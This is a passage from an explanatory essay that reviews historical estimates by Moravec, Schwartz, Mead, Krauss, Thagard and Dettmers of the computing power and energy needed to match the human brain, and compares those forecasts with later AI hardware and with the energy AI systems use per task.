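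McCarthy also used Moravec's own numbers to argue against him. If seeing an image takes a thousand operations and a PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each operation, it should process one image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. The newer KL-10 would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If brute force could solve vision, someone should have been able to demonstrate a program that saw as well as a person, only very slowly, but nobody could. Moravec had written that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, which McCarthy called "simply false".

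He was right about that, and the objection refutes the idea that AI lacked only speed. It is weaker against Moravec's point about research. If a program takes 44 hours to process one image, each failed experiment takes two days, and researchers can't try many ideas. Sharing the machine with other users made programs about ten times slower again.

Few of Moravec's colleagues agreed with him. He thought some feared that funders would decide AI was impractical if researchers admitted how much computing power it needed. He thought others were snobs who wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, in which someone discovers the laws and the engineering is easy. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled McCarthy joking that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

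### How the requirement and the dates moved

A PDP-10 did about a million operations a second, so a million of them would do 10¹². According to Moravec, people at the time considered even this estimate horribly pessimistic. In the mid-1980s he reworked it, starting from the computing power robot vision programs needed to do the retina's job. He scaled this up to the whole brain by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ operations a second, the figure he used in his 1988 book *Mind Children*.

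The better-known figure of 10¹⁴ instructions per second dates from ten years later. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) calculated that a program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. The retina makes a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes 10⁹ instructions per second. This time he scaled up by volume. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

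Sandberg, whose later work on the brain's energy use appeared above, criticised this step in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He wrote that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too low. A smaller multiple would instead mean that the figure was too high. But a separate estimate by Sandberg, based on signals between columns of neurons in the cortex, was a hundred times higher than Moravec's, at 10¹⁶.

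Moravec's requirement thus rose a hundredfold in 22 years, and his predicted dates moved later. In 1978, when he revised the 1976 essay as *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he still thought human equivalence possible "perhaps by the next decade". Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, calculated that ten thousand of the best scientific computers would match a brain but would cost a hundred billion dollars, "an offer easily refused". He expected prices to fall 10,000-fold in 20 years, so that a $10 million machine would be powerful enough by the start of the 21st century. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s.

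Other optimists made similar calculations. Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected a personal computer built from artificial neurons to match it by 2012. The table compares these hardware forecasts with what happened. It treats all operations as equivalent, which overstates the capability of graphics cards, since they are fast at arithmetic but less flexible than ordinary processors.

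| Forecast | Operations per second | Price and date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | 10¹² | $1 million in 1986 | $1 million bought about 10⁸ in the late 1980s |
| Moravec, 1978 | 10¹² | $10 million by about 2000 | Roughly right: in 1998 supercomputers costing about $20 million did a few times 10¹² |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10¹³ | $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 | Too cautious: two $1,000 graphics cards did it in 2015 |
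| Kurzweil, 1992 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | A personal computer in 2012 | The second-fastest supercomputer in the world did 1.6 × 10¹⁶ in 2012 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Cheap machines in the 2020s | A $2,000 graphics card did it in 2025 |

After the first attempt, Moravec's hardware forecasts were good. His date slipped by about 45 years, from 1986 to roughly 2030 for a $1,000 machine. If computing power grows tenfold every five years, three factors account for nearly all of the delay. The computing power available in 1986 fell short of his forecast by a factor of 10,000, which adds twenty years. Asking for a $1,000 machine instead of a $1 million one adds fifteen. People usually argue about his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain, but its hundredfold rise adds only ten.

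### Schwartz's higher estimate

Jacob T. Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist at New York University, was more pessimistic. As McCarthy read his 1986 report *Limits of Artificial Intelligence*, Schwartz blamed the weakness of AI programs mainly on the combinatorial explosion, much as Lighthill had. McCarthy replied in *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (1987) that the programs were "too limited" rather than too slow, because nobody knew how to express the common-sense knowledge they needed. Eleven years after his comments on Moravec, he still thought the main obstacle was a lack of ideas.

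Schwartz (1988), in *The New Connectionism*, estimated what it would take to emulate a brain neuron by neuron. He assumed 100 billion neurons with about 10,000 inputs each. About 100 times a second, each neuron combines those inputs with some 40,000 bytes describing the state of its synapses. He put this at 10 million operations per neuron per second, so the whole brain needs

10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 10¹⁸ operations per second.

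That is a million times Moravec's figure from 1976. Schwartz expected the largest supercomputers of the next decade to reach about 10¹², so even they would be a million times too slow. He considered his inputs uncertain by a factor of about 100. He added that rates "many orders of magnitude lower" might be enough if anyone worked out the logic of what the brain does.

He judged the supply of computing power well. Intel's ASCI Red passed 10¹² operations per second in December 1996, and no supercomputer passed 10¹⁸ until Frontier did in 2022. Nobody has emulated a human brain on any computer, partly because nobody has a map of its connections. Schwartz's estimate may therefore still be reasonable for emulation, but it was far too high for what AI would need to run.

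### Could the machines of 1976 have run today's AI?

A PDP-10's main memory held about 9.4 million bits, enough for the text of two ordinary novels. Kimi K2, a 2025 language model from China, consists of about a trillion numbers. At four bits each, they take up 4 × 10¹² bits, over 400,000 times the PDP-10's memory. Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of these numbers to produce each word or piece of a word, which takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. A PDP-10 with unlimited memory would need about 18 hours to do that many operations.

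Moravec's imaginary million PDP-10s would have done much better. Together they had 9.4 × 10¹² bits of memory, more than twice what Kimi K2 needs, and did 10¹² operations a second. If we ignore the delays in passing data between machines and the PDP-10's slow multiplication, they could have run Kimi K2 at about 15 words or pieces of words a second, faster than most people read. Kimi K2 is over a year old and never matched people at every kind of task. Still, 10¹² operations a second was a respectable guess at the power needed to run a very useful general AI, and it is a millionth of Schwartz's figure. At the half a million dollars Moravec gave as the price of a new PDP-10, a million of them would have cost about $500 billion, more than a quarter of US GDP in 1976.

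The million machines could not have trained Kimi K2, because training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would have kept them all busy for around 95,000 years. The training text was also unavailable, since most of it comes from the internet. The biggest gap in Moravec's 1976 argument is that he counted only the computing power a brain uses while it is working and left out whatever it takes to produce one.

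By 1998 Moravec had largely filled this gap. He noted that a robot can copy what another robot has learned, so factories could do the training on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the machines inside the robots. That would be a thousand times his 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 10¹⁷. In a year, a computer of that speed does about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the same as Kimi K2's training. The match is partly luck, but he was right that training would be done on much more powerful computers and the results copied. Open Philanthropy's *New report on how much computational power it takes* describes later work that uses brain estimates to estimate when training various kinds of AI will become feasible.

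Small programs make McCarthy's claim more plausible. In 2017 Google researchers published MobileNet, a family of image-recognition networks for phones. The smallest has about half a million numbers and needs 41 million multiplications and additions per picture. At eight bits per number it would have fitted into a PDP-10, which could have processed a picture in roughly ten minutes. The network picks the right label out of a thousand about half the time. This is well short of human vision but far better than any program of 1976 could do, so better programming could have achieved a great deal on the existing machines. However, finding those half a million numbers required training on over a million labelled photographs, which would have taken a PDP-10 at least a thousand years.

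McCarthy was also right that computing power alone would not be enough. A single AI chip from 2022 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the billionfold increase he had imagined, but the programs of 1976 would only give the same answers faster on it. He was waiting for ways of expressing common sense in logic, but the approach that worked was neural networks. Researchers could develop them only by running enormous numbers of experiments on fast computers, as Moravec had recommended.

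### The optimists' mistake

Intelligent programs did not appear soon after computers reached the brain's estimated computing power, although the optimists had assumed that this much power would be enough for human-level AI. Supercomputers passed Moravec's first estimate of the power required in 1996 and his last, 10¹⁴, in 2005. *Energy efficient brain simulator outperforms supercomputers* (2013) reports that in 2012 IBM used Sequoia, the supercomputer in the table above, to simulate more than 530 billion neurons, several times as many as a human brain has. Sequoia was 160 times as fast as Moravec's last estimate required, but the simulation showed no sign of intelligence. AI that could talk about almost anything reached the public ten years after that simulation.

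Moravec had foreseen part of this delay. In 1998, he asked why anyone would use a $20 million supercomputer to develop one artificial human when millions of real ones were available cheaply. He argued that AI would have to wait until the computing power was affordable. That is roughly what happened, since the big advances came once researchers could buy thousands of times the brain's estimated computing power. But companies then spent far more than $20 million to train a single model, because they could sell copies of it to millions of customers.

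The economist Robin Hanson pressed Moravec on the same question in the 1998 commentary. If computing power sets the pace, Hanson asked, why not dismiss most AI researchers and give the rest supercomputers? Moravec answered with a toy model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers reach full AI in year 20. Ten researchers with a hundred times the money each would have the hardware by year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error. He thus conceded that AI needs more than hardware. Hanson also pointed out that progress had followed computer speed in chess, speech and vision, and that many researchers had avoided those fields because they thought progress there depended on speed. Other fields might be short of knowledge instead. Moravec agreed that intelligence would take terabytes of knowledge as well as fast computers, but he had no comparable forecast of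 when machines would acquire that knowledge.

His dates for intelligence were much less consistent than his dates for hardware. In 1978, Moravec expected "truly smart machines by 2010". He based this on a progression from electronic switches by 1920 to computers by 1950 and semi-intelligent machines by 1980, steps that he matched with 300-million-year stages in the evolution of brains. No truly smart machines had appeared by 2010. In *Mind Children*, he predicted human equivalence in 2028, 40 years away. At the end of the 1990s, in *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robots would begin to rival human intelligence by 2050. Lifland and colleagues now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, so the 2028 date, which looked wild for most of the time since he published it, may turn out to be close.

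## Krauss, 2015: matching a brain would take ten terawatts

Moravec expected engineers to eliminate most of the energy waste in computers. Carver Mead, a chip designer at the California Institute of Technology, tried to estimate how much they could eliminate, and his answer was more pessimistic. His 1990 paper *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* compared the energy that chips and brains use per operation.

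### Mead's comparison

A typical microprocessor of the time did about 10 million operations a second on one watt, or 10⁻⁷ joules per operation. A whole computer used about a hundred times as much. For the brain, Mead counted one operation each time a nerve pulse reached a synapse. He assumed 10¹⁵ synapses and ten pulses a second at each, which gives

10¹⁵ × 10 = 10¹⁶ operations per second.

The brain does this on a few watts, so each operation costs roughly 10⁻¹⁶ joules, a billionth of what the chip used.

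Mead thought the gap would shrink only to a factor of ten million. He believed transistors could become about ten times narrower before they stopped working, which would cut the energy per operation about a hundredfold, to 10⁻⁹ joules. Matching a brain would still take ten megawatts.

Mead concluded that engineers had "something fundamental to learn from the brain", not that AI was impractical, because the waste came from how they used transistors. Switching a single transistor took only about a millionth of the energy of an operation. Charging the wires between transistors multiplied the energy by 100, and switching about 10,000 transistors in a typical operation multiplied it by another 10,000. Mead was already building chips that computed with continuously varying currents, including an artificial retina, and he called such systems neuromorphic.

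Stanford's *Our Technology*, a page by a laboratory that builds neuromorphic chips, credits Mead with correctly predicting the ten-million-fold gap. That is fair for general-purpose processors, if one compares an instruction with a signal at a synapse, but wrong for the chips that run AI. NVIDIA lists a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its 2026 Rubin chips at 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, using 16-bit numbers. That is about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP, including cooling and everything else on the site, which makes it 1,600 times as efficient as the best Mead could foresee for a chip alone. At this rate, his 10¹⁶ operations a second would take about six kilowatts.

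### Krauss's 120 years

Lawrence Krauss, a physicist at Arizona State University, made a much more pessimistic comparison 25 years later. The website Edge had asked many writers and scientists about machines that think. In *What, Me Worry?*, Krauss (2015) said he was mostly excited about them, but thought they would need an architecture that "bears little resemblance to current computers". He also thought they were unlikely to compete with consciousness in the near term.

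His evidence was a short calculation. With the computers of 2015, a machine with the storage and processing ability of a human mind would need more than ten terawatts, over half of all the power humanity used. A brain uses about ten watts. The ratio is 10¹², and the number of operations per joule had been doubling about every three years, so

log₂(10¹²) ≈ 40 doublings, and 40 × 3 = 120 years.

Krauss added that 40 doublings were extremely unlikely "without essentially changing the way computers compute", but he saw no obstacle in principle to a self-aware machine.

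Krauss didn't explain where the ten terawatts came from, and the figure is hard to reconcile with Mead's. Whole computers in 1990 used 10⁻⁵ joules per operation. At that efficiency, matching Mead's estimate of the brain's processing rate would have taken 100 gigawatts, a hundredth of what Krauss thought necessary after another 25 years of progress.

The 120 years is also the wait for a computer that can match a mind on ten watts, but a human-level AI would still be practical if it ran in a data centre on far more power. A large nuclear reactor produces about a gigawatt. On Krauss's figures, a computer that could match a mind on one gigawatt was about 13 doublings, or 40 years, away.

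### Sandberg's reply

Sandberg began his 2016 reply with objections that didn't depend on Krauss's numbers. He said that few AI developers thought they had to stay with current architectures, and that consciousness was probably irrelevant to how well a machine could solve problems. He also said that most people who worried about superintelligence didn't claim it would arrive soon, only that making it safe might take a long time.

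He then worked backwards from the ten terawatts to the number of operations Krauss must have been assuming. For the average computer in use, he took 25 nanojoules per operation:

10¹³ watts / (25 × 10⁻⁹ joules) = 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

This is higher than most estimates of the brain's computing power. Of the estimates Sandberg had collected with Bostrom, only Thagard's was in the same range. Assuming graphics chips that use one nanojoule per operation would raise the figure to 10²² operations per second. A single chip doing 10¹¹ operations per second would then have a hundred-billionth of a brain's power, yet chips like this could already turn speech into text reasonably well. Sandberg didn't believe that understanding speech was such a tiny part of what a brain does.

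The figure of 25 nanojoules per operation looks too high. It corresponds to an estimate that the world's computers drew 2.5 terawatts, but all the world's power stations generated only about 2.8 terawatts of electricity in 2015. If computers used a tenth of that and did the same number of operations, the average was about 3 nanojoules per operation, and ten terawatts would have powered nearly 4 × 10²¹ operations a second. The correction therefore makes Krauss's figure even harder to defend. With ten terawatts, Titan X chips would have done 2.5 × 10²³ operations a second, over thirty times the number of bits that a 20-watt brain can erase in a second under the Landauer limit.

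Sandberg's correction of the doubling time was less sound. He cited Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, under which the energy per operation halves every 1.57 years. That would cut Krauss's wait to 63 years. But the law describes the whole period since the first computers. Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* reports that after 2000, efficiency at full load was doubling only every 2.6 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives 3.0 years for graphics chips used in machine learning. Krauss had written about "the past decade", and for that decade his figure was closer than Sandberg's.

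Sandberg's most important objection was that AI doesn't have to work the way a brain does. Even simulating a neuron can take much less computation than the standard detailed model uses. That model takes about 1,200 FLOP to simulate a millisecond, but the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich designed one that needs 13 and may be good enough to get the right behaviour. Special-purpose chips could save another factor of 10 to 100. A computer can also use methods that a brain probably can't, such as adjusting every connection in a network by calculating how much each contributed to an error. The brain's energy use therefore shows that thinking on 20 watts is possible, but it is weak evidence of how much energy another method would need.

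This has held up well. Google had a special-purpose chip for neural networks in its data centres by 2015. Mead (2022), in *Neuromorphic Engineering*, cites the company's claim that the chip did 30 to 80 times as many operations per joule as ordinary processors and graphics chips of the same generation. The methods also turned out to need little computation. Kimi K2 can run on 10¹² operations a second, which is one 400-millionth of the number Sandberg inferred from Krauss's ten terawatts.

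### The same sum with better chips

The table repeats the calculation for three estimates of how much computation the brain does, each applied to Sandberg's average computer, the Titan X and NVIDIA's Rubin data centre.

| Operations per second | Average computer, 2015 | Titan X, 2015 | Rubin data centre, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's middle figure) | 25 MW | 40 kW | 0.6 kW |
| 10¹⁶ (ten pulses a second at 10¹⁵ synapses) | 250 MW | 400 kW | 6 kW |
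| 4 × 10²⁰ (implied by ten terawatts) | 10 TW | 16 GW | 250 MW |

Just choosing a good chip in 2015 would have reduced the ten terawatts to 16 gigawatts. By 2026 the figure was 250 megawatts, less than the 300 or so that xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer at the time, needed in March 2025. Both estimates assume that the chips run at peak speed. Real programs often run at half that speed or less, so the true 2026 figure might be 500 megawatts or more.

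Much of the improvement since 2015 comes from using shorter numbers. The Titan X's speed is for 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits, and the Rubin figure is for 16-bit numbers, which carry two or three. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the Rubin data centre would need 7.7 gigawatts, about half of what the Titan X would need. (This slightly understates Rubin's improvement, because the Titan X figure covers only the graphics card.) For a precise physical simulation, energy efficiency has therefore improved much less than the table suggests. Neural networks work well with short numbers, though, and there is evidence that the brain works with imprecise ones too. One estimate is that the strength of a synapse stores about 4.7 bits.

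Including the gain from shorter numbers, the energy per operation fell 64-fold between the Titan X and Rubin. That is six doublings of efficiency in about eleven years, compared with fewer than four at Krauss's pace. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found a doubling every two years among the leading AI chips. Krauss expected each doubling to require a "relatively radical change in technology". Engineers made transistors smaller, added circuits that do little except multiply tables of numbers, and shortened the numbers. The resulting chips are more specialised than a 2015 computer but still recognisably digital.

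### A model and a person at work

A more direct test is to calculate how long a 20-watt brain could run on the electricity a current model uses for a task.

A short chatbot reply takes about as much energy as a human brain uses in a minute. In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, Oviedo and colleagues (2026) estimate that a large model running on well-managed servers uses a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query, with the middle half of the estimates between 0.16 and 0.60. The typical reply has 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), or perhaps 150 to 220 words, which is more than most people could write in a minute.

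Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, compared the energy that brains and language models use per word. People talk at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. Twelve language models running on NVIDIA chips used less than that. The brain also keeps the body alive and monitors its surroundings while a person talks, but Olin-Ammentorp counts all of its power because it can't switch those jobs off. If a word is two tokens, as he assumes, Oviedo's median comes to about 7 joules per word, so a large commercial model uses roughly as much energy per word as the brain of a person talking. Talking is a poor measure of thought, though, and most people write much more slowly than they speak, so their brains use more energy per written word.

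Models that reason at length before answering use much more energy. Mytton reports in *Energy use of AI inference*, from the same research, that a reply of 5,000 tokens takes 3.91 watt-hours, 13 times as much as a short one. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) measured the open model Qwen 3 32B with and without reasoning, and found that it used 23 times as much energy per response on problem solving. Its answers were about eleven times as long, and each token took about twice as much energy because long answers fill up the chip's memory, so it can serve fewer users at once.

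Agents, which work through a task in many steps, use the most electricity. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) derived the energy per token from a published estimate for an ordinary query and applied it to his own logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. His median session came to 41 watt-hours. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather made a similar estimate in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026) and got about 600 watt-hours, with a range of 250 to 1,200. He is a heavy user who often runs several agents on large data analyses.

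| Work | Electricity | A 20-watt brain could run for | A 100-watt body could run for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chatbot reply | 0.31 Wh | 56 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Reply with long reasoning | 3.9 Wh | 12 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Coding session, lighter user | 41 Wh | 2 hours | 25 minutes |
| Coding session, heavier user | 600 Wh | 30 hours | 6 hours |

The AI uses less energy than a person's brain or body if its work would have taken the person longer than the time in the table. A heavy coding session has to replace more than 30 hours of human work to use less energy than the brain. Some sessions may do that, since a week-long task like those in METR's tests would take a person 40 hours, and their brain would use 800 watt-hours in that time. But plenty of sessions must replace far less work, and in those the brain uses much less energy than the AI.

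Hausfather's agents used about 3 kilowatt-hours a day, which averages 375 watts over eight working hours, or the power of about 19 brains. But the brain of someone who works 40 hours a week uses energy for all 168 hours, about 3.4 kilowatt-hours a week, and Hausfather's laptop draws about 50 watts, more than his brain. These estimates are rough because Anthropic doesn't publish the energy its models use. Even if they are wrong by a factor of ten, the gap is far smaller than the factor of 10¹² between Krauss's computer and a brain.

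These figures leave out the energy used to create the models. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) includes a share of that energy and still gets only 0.6 watt-hours for a free chatbot's reply.

Two of Krauss's three inputs were therefore reasonable. The brain uses about 20 watts, not ten, which makes little difference, and the three-year doubling time was about right for its period. The ten terawatts were wrong, or at least irrelevant to what AI would need. Krauss's doubt about machines that rival consciousness is hard to check, since nobody agrees on how to tell whether a machine is conscious. If "thinking" means doing intellectual work, his claim about architecture has held up badly, because the chips that now do so much of that work descend from the graphics cards of 2015. It is too early to judge his date of 2135 for a ten-watt mind. Starting from Rubin, efficiency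 would have to double about 25 times for ten watts to supply the required 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, or six times for Carlsmith's 10¹⁵.

### Where the brain is still ahead

Claims that the brain is far more efficient than AI are still common. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, writes that brains use orders of magnitude less power than the most capable AI models for comparable intelligence. The paper defines a measure, power divided by a weighted score on a set of tasks, and uses the Landauer limit to prove lower bounds on it. It doesn't measure any model or brain, so it can't show whether the claim is true.

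A comparison based on operations depends on what a synapse does. Olin-Ammentorp assumes 0.7 pulses a second and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, which gives the brain 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips he examined fell below that range, though some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or reached its lower end. The Rubin data centre performs 7 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, or 3.5 trillion synaptic operations if each signal at a synapse counts as both a multiplication and an addition. By this count, the brain is at most about ten times as efficient as the data centre.

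Mead's figure of 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation would make the brain 6,000 times as energy-efficient as Rubin's 16-bit arithmetic. But Mead assumed ten pulses a second, and Sandberg cites a study of the brain's metabolism that rules out an average above about three. At three pulses a second and the brain's full 20 watts, the advantage shrinks to about a hundredfold.

All of this assumes that a synapse just multiplies two numbers. If matching a brain meant simulating each synapse with the detailed 1,200-FLOP model, it would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s, and the Rubin data centre would need about 600 megawatts, 30 million times the brain's 20 watts. That difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to emulate a brain.

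The brain also learns on much less energy. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that a human body uses about as much energy in 25 years as it takes to train a model with 10 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. According to Ostrovsky, training the final version of xAI's Grok 4 took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. The company could copy the trained model as often as it liked, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. But a person keeps learning without using extra energy, while a model generally needs more training to acquire a new skill permanently.

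Memory may be the brain's clearest advantage. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that its synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes, 200 to 2,000 times as much as the largest single AI chip in his survey. Krauss included storage in his comparison, so the power needed to match it is relevant here. A rack of 72 Rubin chips has 20.7 terabytes of fast memory and, at 2.5 kilowatts per chip, accounts for about 180 kilowatts of the data centre's power. Matching the brain's storage would take 3 to 29 racks, or roughly 0.5 to 5 megawatts, which is far more than the brain's 20 watts but far less than Krauss's ten terawatts.

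Because the memory is separate from the circuits that do the arithmetic, a chip spends much of its energy fetching the model's numbers. Companies spread this cost by answering many users at once, which they call batching. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token for a batch of b users as

E(b) = (mb + k) / b = m + k/b,

where m is the extra energy for each user's token and k is the cost of loading the model, which all the users share. With a large batch, k/b almost disappears. With one user, it is all there. The low figures for chatbots depend on having a crowd of customers, while a brain runs efficiently with one. A robot that had to carry its own large model would lose this saving.

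At each step, agents also waste energy rereading what they have already read or written, which a person doesn't have to do. This rereading accounted for 96% of the 3.2 billion tokens in Hausfather's logs. Rereading a stored token does take much less energy than processing a new one, perhaps a tenth as much.

In 2022 Mead was still making much the same complaint, that digital chips spend most of their energy moving data around. He estimated that an analog chip could run a large trained network on a ten-thousandth of the power of a digital one if it stored each of the network's numbers as an electric charge where the number was used. However, noise would build up from layer to layer, and updating the network would be slow and awkward. At the time, engineers had tried the idea only on a small scale.

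## Dettmers, 2015: the brain computes too much to be matched this century

Unlike Krauss, two other critics said how much computation they thought a brain does. Both reached very large numbers by counting things that the usual estimates leave out.

The first was the philosopher Paul Thagard, who complained in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002) that Kurzweil and Moravec had ignored the brain's chemistry. A typical cell contains about a billion protein molecules, and some of them work as switches, so he tried counting every protein in the brain as a processor. A billion proteins in each of 100 billion neurons makes 10²⁰, but the paper mistakenly gives 10¹⁷. Thagard then supposed that the hormones released by one neuron might influence a million others, and multiplied 10¹⁷ by a million to get 10²³ calculations per second. (The table of brain estimates above wrongly gives his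 figure as 10²¹.) Starting from 10²⁰ would have given 10²⁶. Both 10²³ and 10²⁶ are above the Landauer ceiling for a 20-watt brain, 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second.

Thagard wasn't sure that a protein should count as a processor. He also noted that Kurzweil's trend would pass 10²³ by 2060, so a requirement about five million times higher would delay the machines by only 40 years.

### A neuron as a small neural network

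Tim Dettmers made a more detailed case in July 2015, in his blog post *The Brain vs Deep Learning*. He had not yet started his doctorate, but he had built systems for training neural networks on clusters of graphics chips and knew what slows them down. He was answering Kurzweil, who expected computers to match the brain's computing power by about 2020 and human-level AI to follow by about 2030.

Estimates of the brain's computation usually multiply the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron and the firing rate. Dettmers thought these estimates missed most of the computation because it happens inside individual neurons. Neurons receive signals on branching fibres called dendrites. If the voltage in one branch gets high enough, the branch produces its own spike, which strengthens the signals in neighbouring branches and sometimes makes the whole neuron fire. Until 2013, experimenters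 didn't have good evidence that these dendritic spikes help to process information.

Dettmers thought this resembled a convolutional network, then the best kind of neural network for recognising images. It slides a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across a picture. At each position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the values underneath and adds up the results. A step called max-pooling then keeps the largest result in each neighbourhood, and Dettmers thought dendritic spikes did something similar. He concluded that one neuron was about as complex as a network with two layers of filters.

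The sizes of the filters come from the shapes of the neurons. Granule cells are tiny but make up 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. They have about four dendrites, and Dettmers gave each dendrite three branches. Purkinje cells are enormous, with about 1,000 dendrites, to which he gave ten branches each, but there are only about 100 million of them. He also needed a length of time. People take 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of video, so he settled on five time steps. That makes

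granule cell: 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 numbers per filter

Purkinje cell: 10 × 1,000 × 5 = 50,000 numbers per filter.

Both kinds of cell are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Dettmers believed that the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computation, while the cortex collects the results and acts on them.

The total uses an average neuron, with 10,000 synapses and 50 dendrites of five branches each, updated 200 times a second. A reader, Takayuki Muranushi, wrote out the multiplication in the comments:

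86 billion × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (50 × 5 × 5) = 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

Dettmers called this a lower bound, because it leaves out learning, proteins, genes and the glial cells that surround neurons.

Some of the inputs contradict each other. Dettmers's list of reference numbers gives the whole brain 10 trillion synapses and 300 billion dendrites, but the formula implies 860 trillion and 4.3 trillion. Using the list's numbers lowers the total to about 9 × 10¹⁷. Most counts put the synapses at 100 trillion or more, so the list's synapse count is probably wrong and the formula's closer. The formula also multiplies by 200 time steps a second, but the time steps are frames of video, which come 30 times a second. Changing only that number to 30 would give 1.6 × 10²⁰.

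Almost all of the cerebellum's share comes from its Purkinje cells. Because each has 100,000 synapses, the same method gives 5 × 10²⁰ for them, about half the total, though they make up roughly a thousandth of the neurons. The 50 billion granule cells add only 4.5 × 10¹⁶. But people can think without a cerebellum. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman born without one. She had learned to walk and talk late and was unsteady on her feet, but she was married and had a daughter.

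### Twenty-one doublings

For the supply, Dettmers started from Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine that was then the fastest supercomputer in the world. The usual ranking relies on a test called Linpack, on which Tianhe-2 did 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He preferred a newer test, HPCG, which makes the processors fetch and exchange far more data, as many scientific programs do. On HPCG, Tianhe-2 managed only 0.58 × 10¹⁵, so

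log₂(1.075 × 10²¹ / 0.58 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 21 doublings.

The required doublings take until 2053 at 1.8 years each, which he gave as the average of the previous 60 years, or until 2078 at three years each, which he considered more realistic. Starting from the Linpack speed would have removed six of the doublings, or 18 years at the slower rate.

His earliest date, 2037, is wrongly labelled "Moore's Law". Moore's law says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so the 21 doublings required would take until 2057. Reaching 21 doublings in 22 years means doubling roughly every year. The fastest supercomputers improved at close to that rate between December 1996 and May 2008, when they went from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations a second, doubling about every 14 months.

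Dettmers suspected that even 2078 was too early. His estimate of the computing power required was a minimum, and he expected neural networks to run less efficiently than the HPCG benchmark because the processors training them must constantly exchange updates. He thought the date could fall after 2100, and concluded that a "technological singularity", in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones, was unlikely this century.

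### Simulating a neuron and doing its job

In *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) checked each factor in the multiplication. He accepted the number of neurons and more or less accepted the 200 updates a second. He objected mainly to multiplying synapses by branches, which assumes a separate calculation for every pair of synapse and branch, although each synapse sits on only one branch. A sensible program would first work out what each synapse does and then combine the results branch by branch, which takes about 10,000 + 250 steps per neuron instead of 10,000 × 250.

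Byrnes also saw no need to recalculate five past moments for the synapses and another five for the branches, since a program can keep a running record of the neuron's state and update it. Most synapses are silent at any given moment, which saves roughly another factor of ten in computation. Altogether, his changes reduced the simulation's total by a factor of about 50,000. He asked people not to treat the result as his own estimate of what the brain needs, because he was only arguing that the figure of 10²¹ was unsupported.

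Readers of the original post had raised the same problem. Muranushi added where Dettmers had multiplied, and got 4.4 × 10¹⁹. Another reader, Herbert, pointed out that calculating the dendrites once per time step, for all the incoming signals together, would bring the answer close to Kurzweil's. Dettmers replied that the number of operations in a convolution is the product of its dimensions. That is true of a convolution computed in the most direct way, but it doesn't show that a neuron computes one. He admitted that modeling a continuous process in discrete steps was "ugly", but said he knew no better way to compare brains with computers.

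A reader named Anton raised a more general objection, which would apply even if the multiplication were right. Anton noted that engineers have models of a single transistor that take a lot of computation to run. Multiplying that computation by the number of transistors in a processor would make the processor seem far more powerful than it is. Dettmers called this "a good point" but still thought a rich model was reasonable, since a brain may have to do a lot of useless processing to find what is useful.

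Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, developed the same idea with a pocket calculator. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It can also get the answer by simulating the calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, but that takes orders of magnitude longer. He later added a real example, the Super Nintendo games console of 1990, whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful emulator struggled to run it at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which had a clock speed a thousand times higher. Emulators that were just good enough to play the games had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

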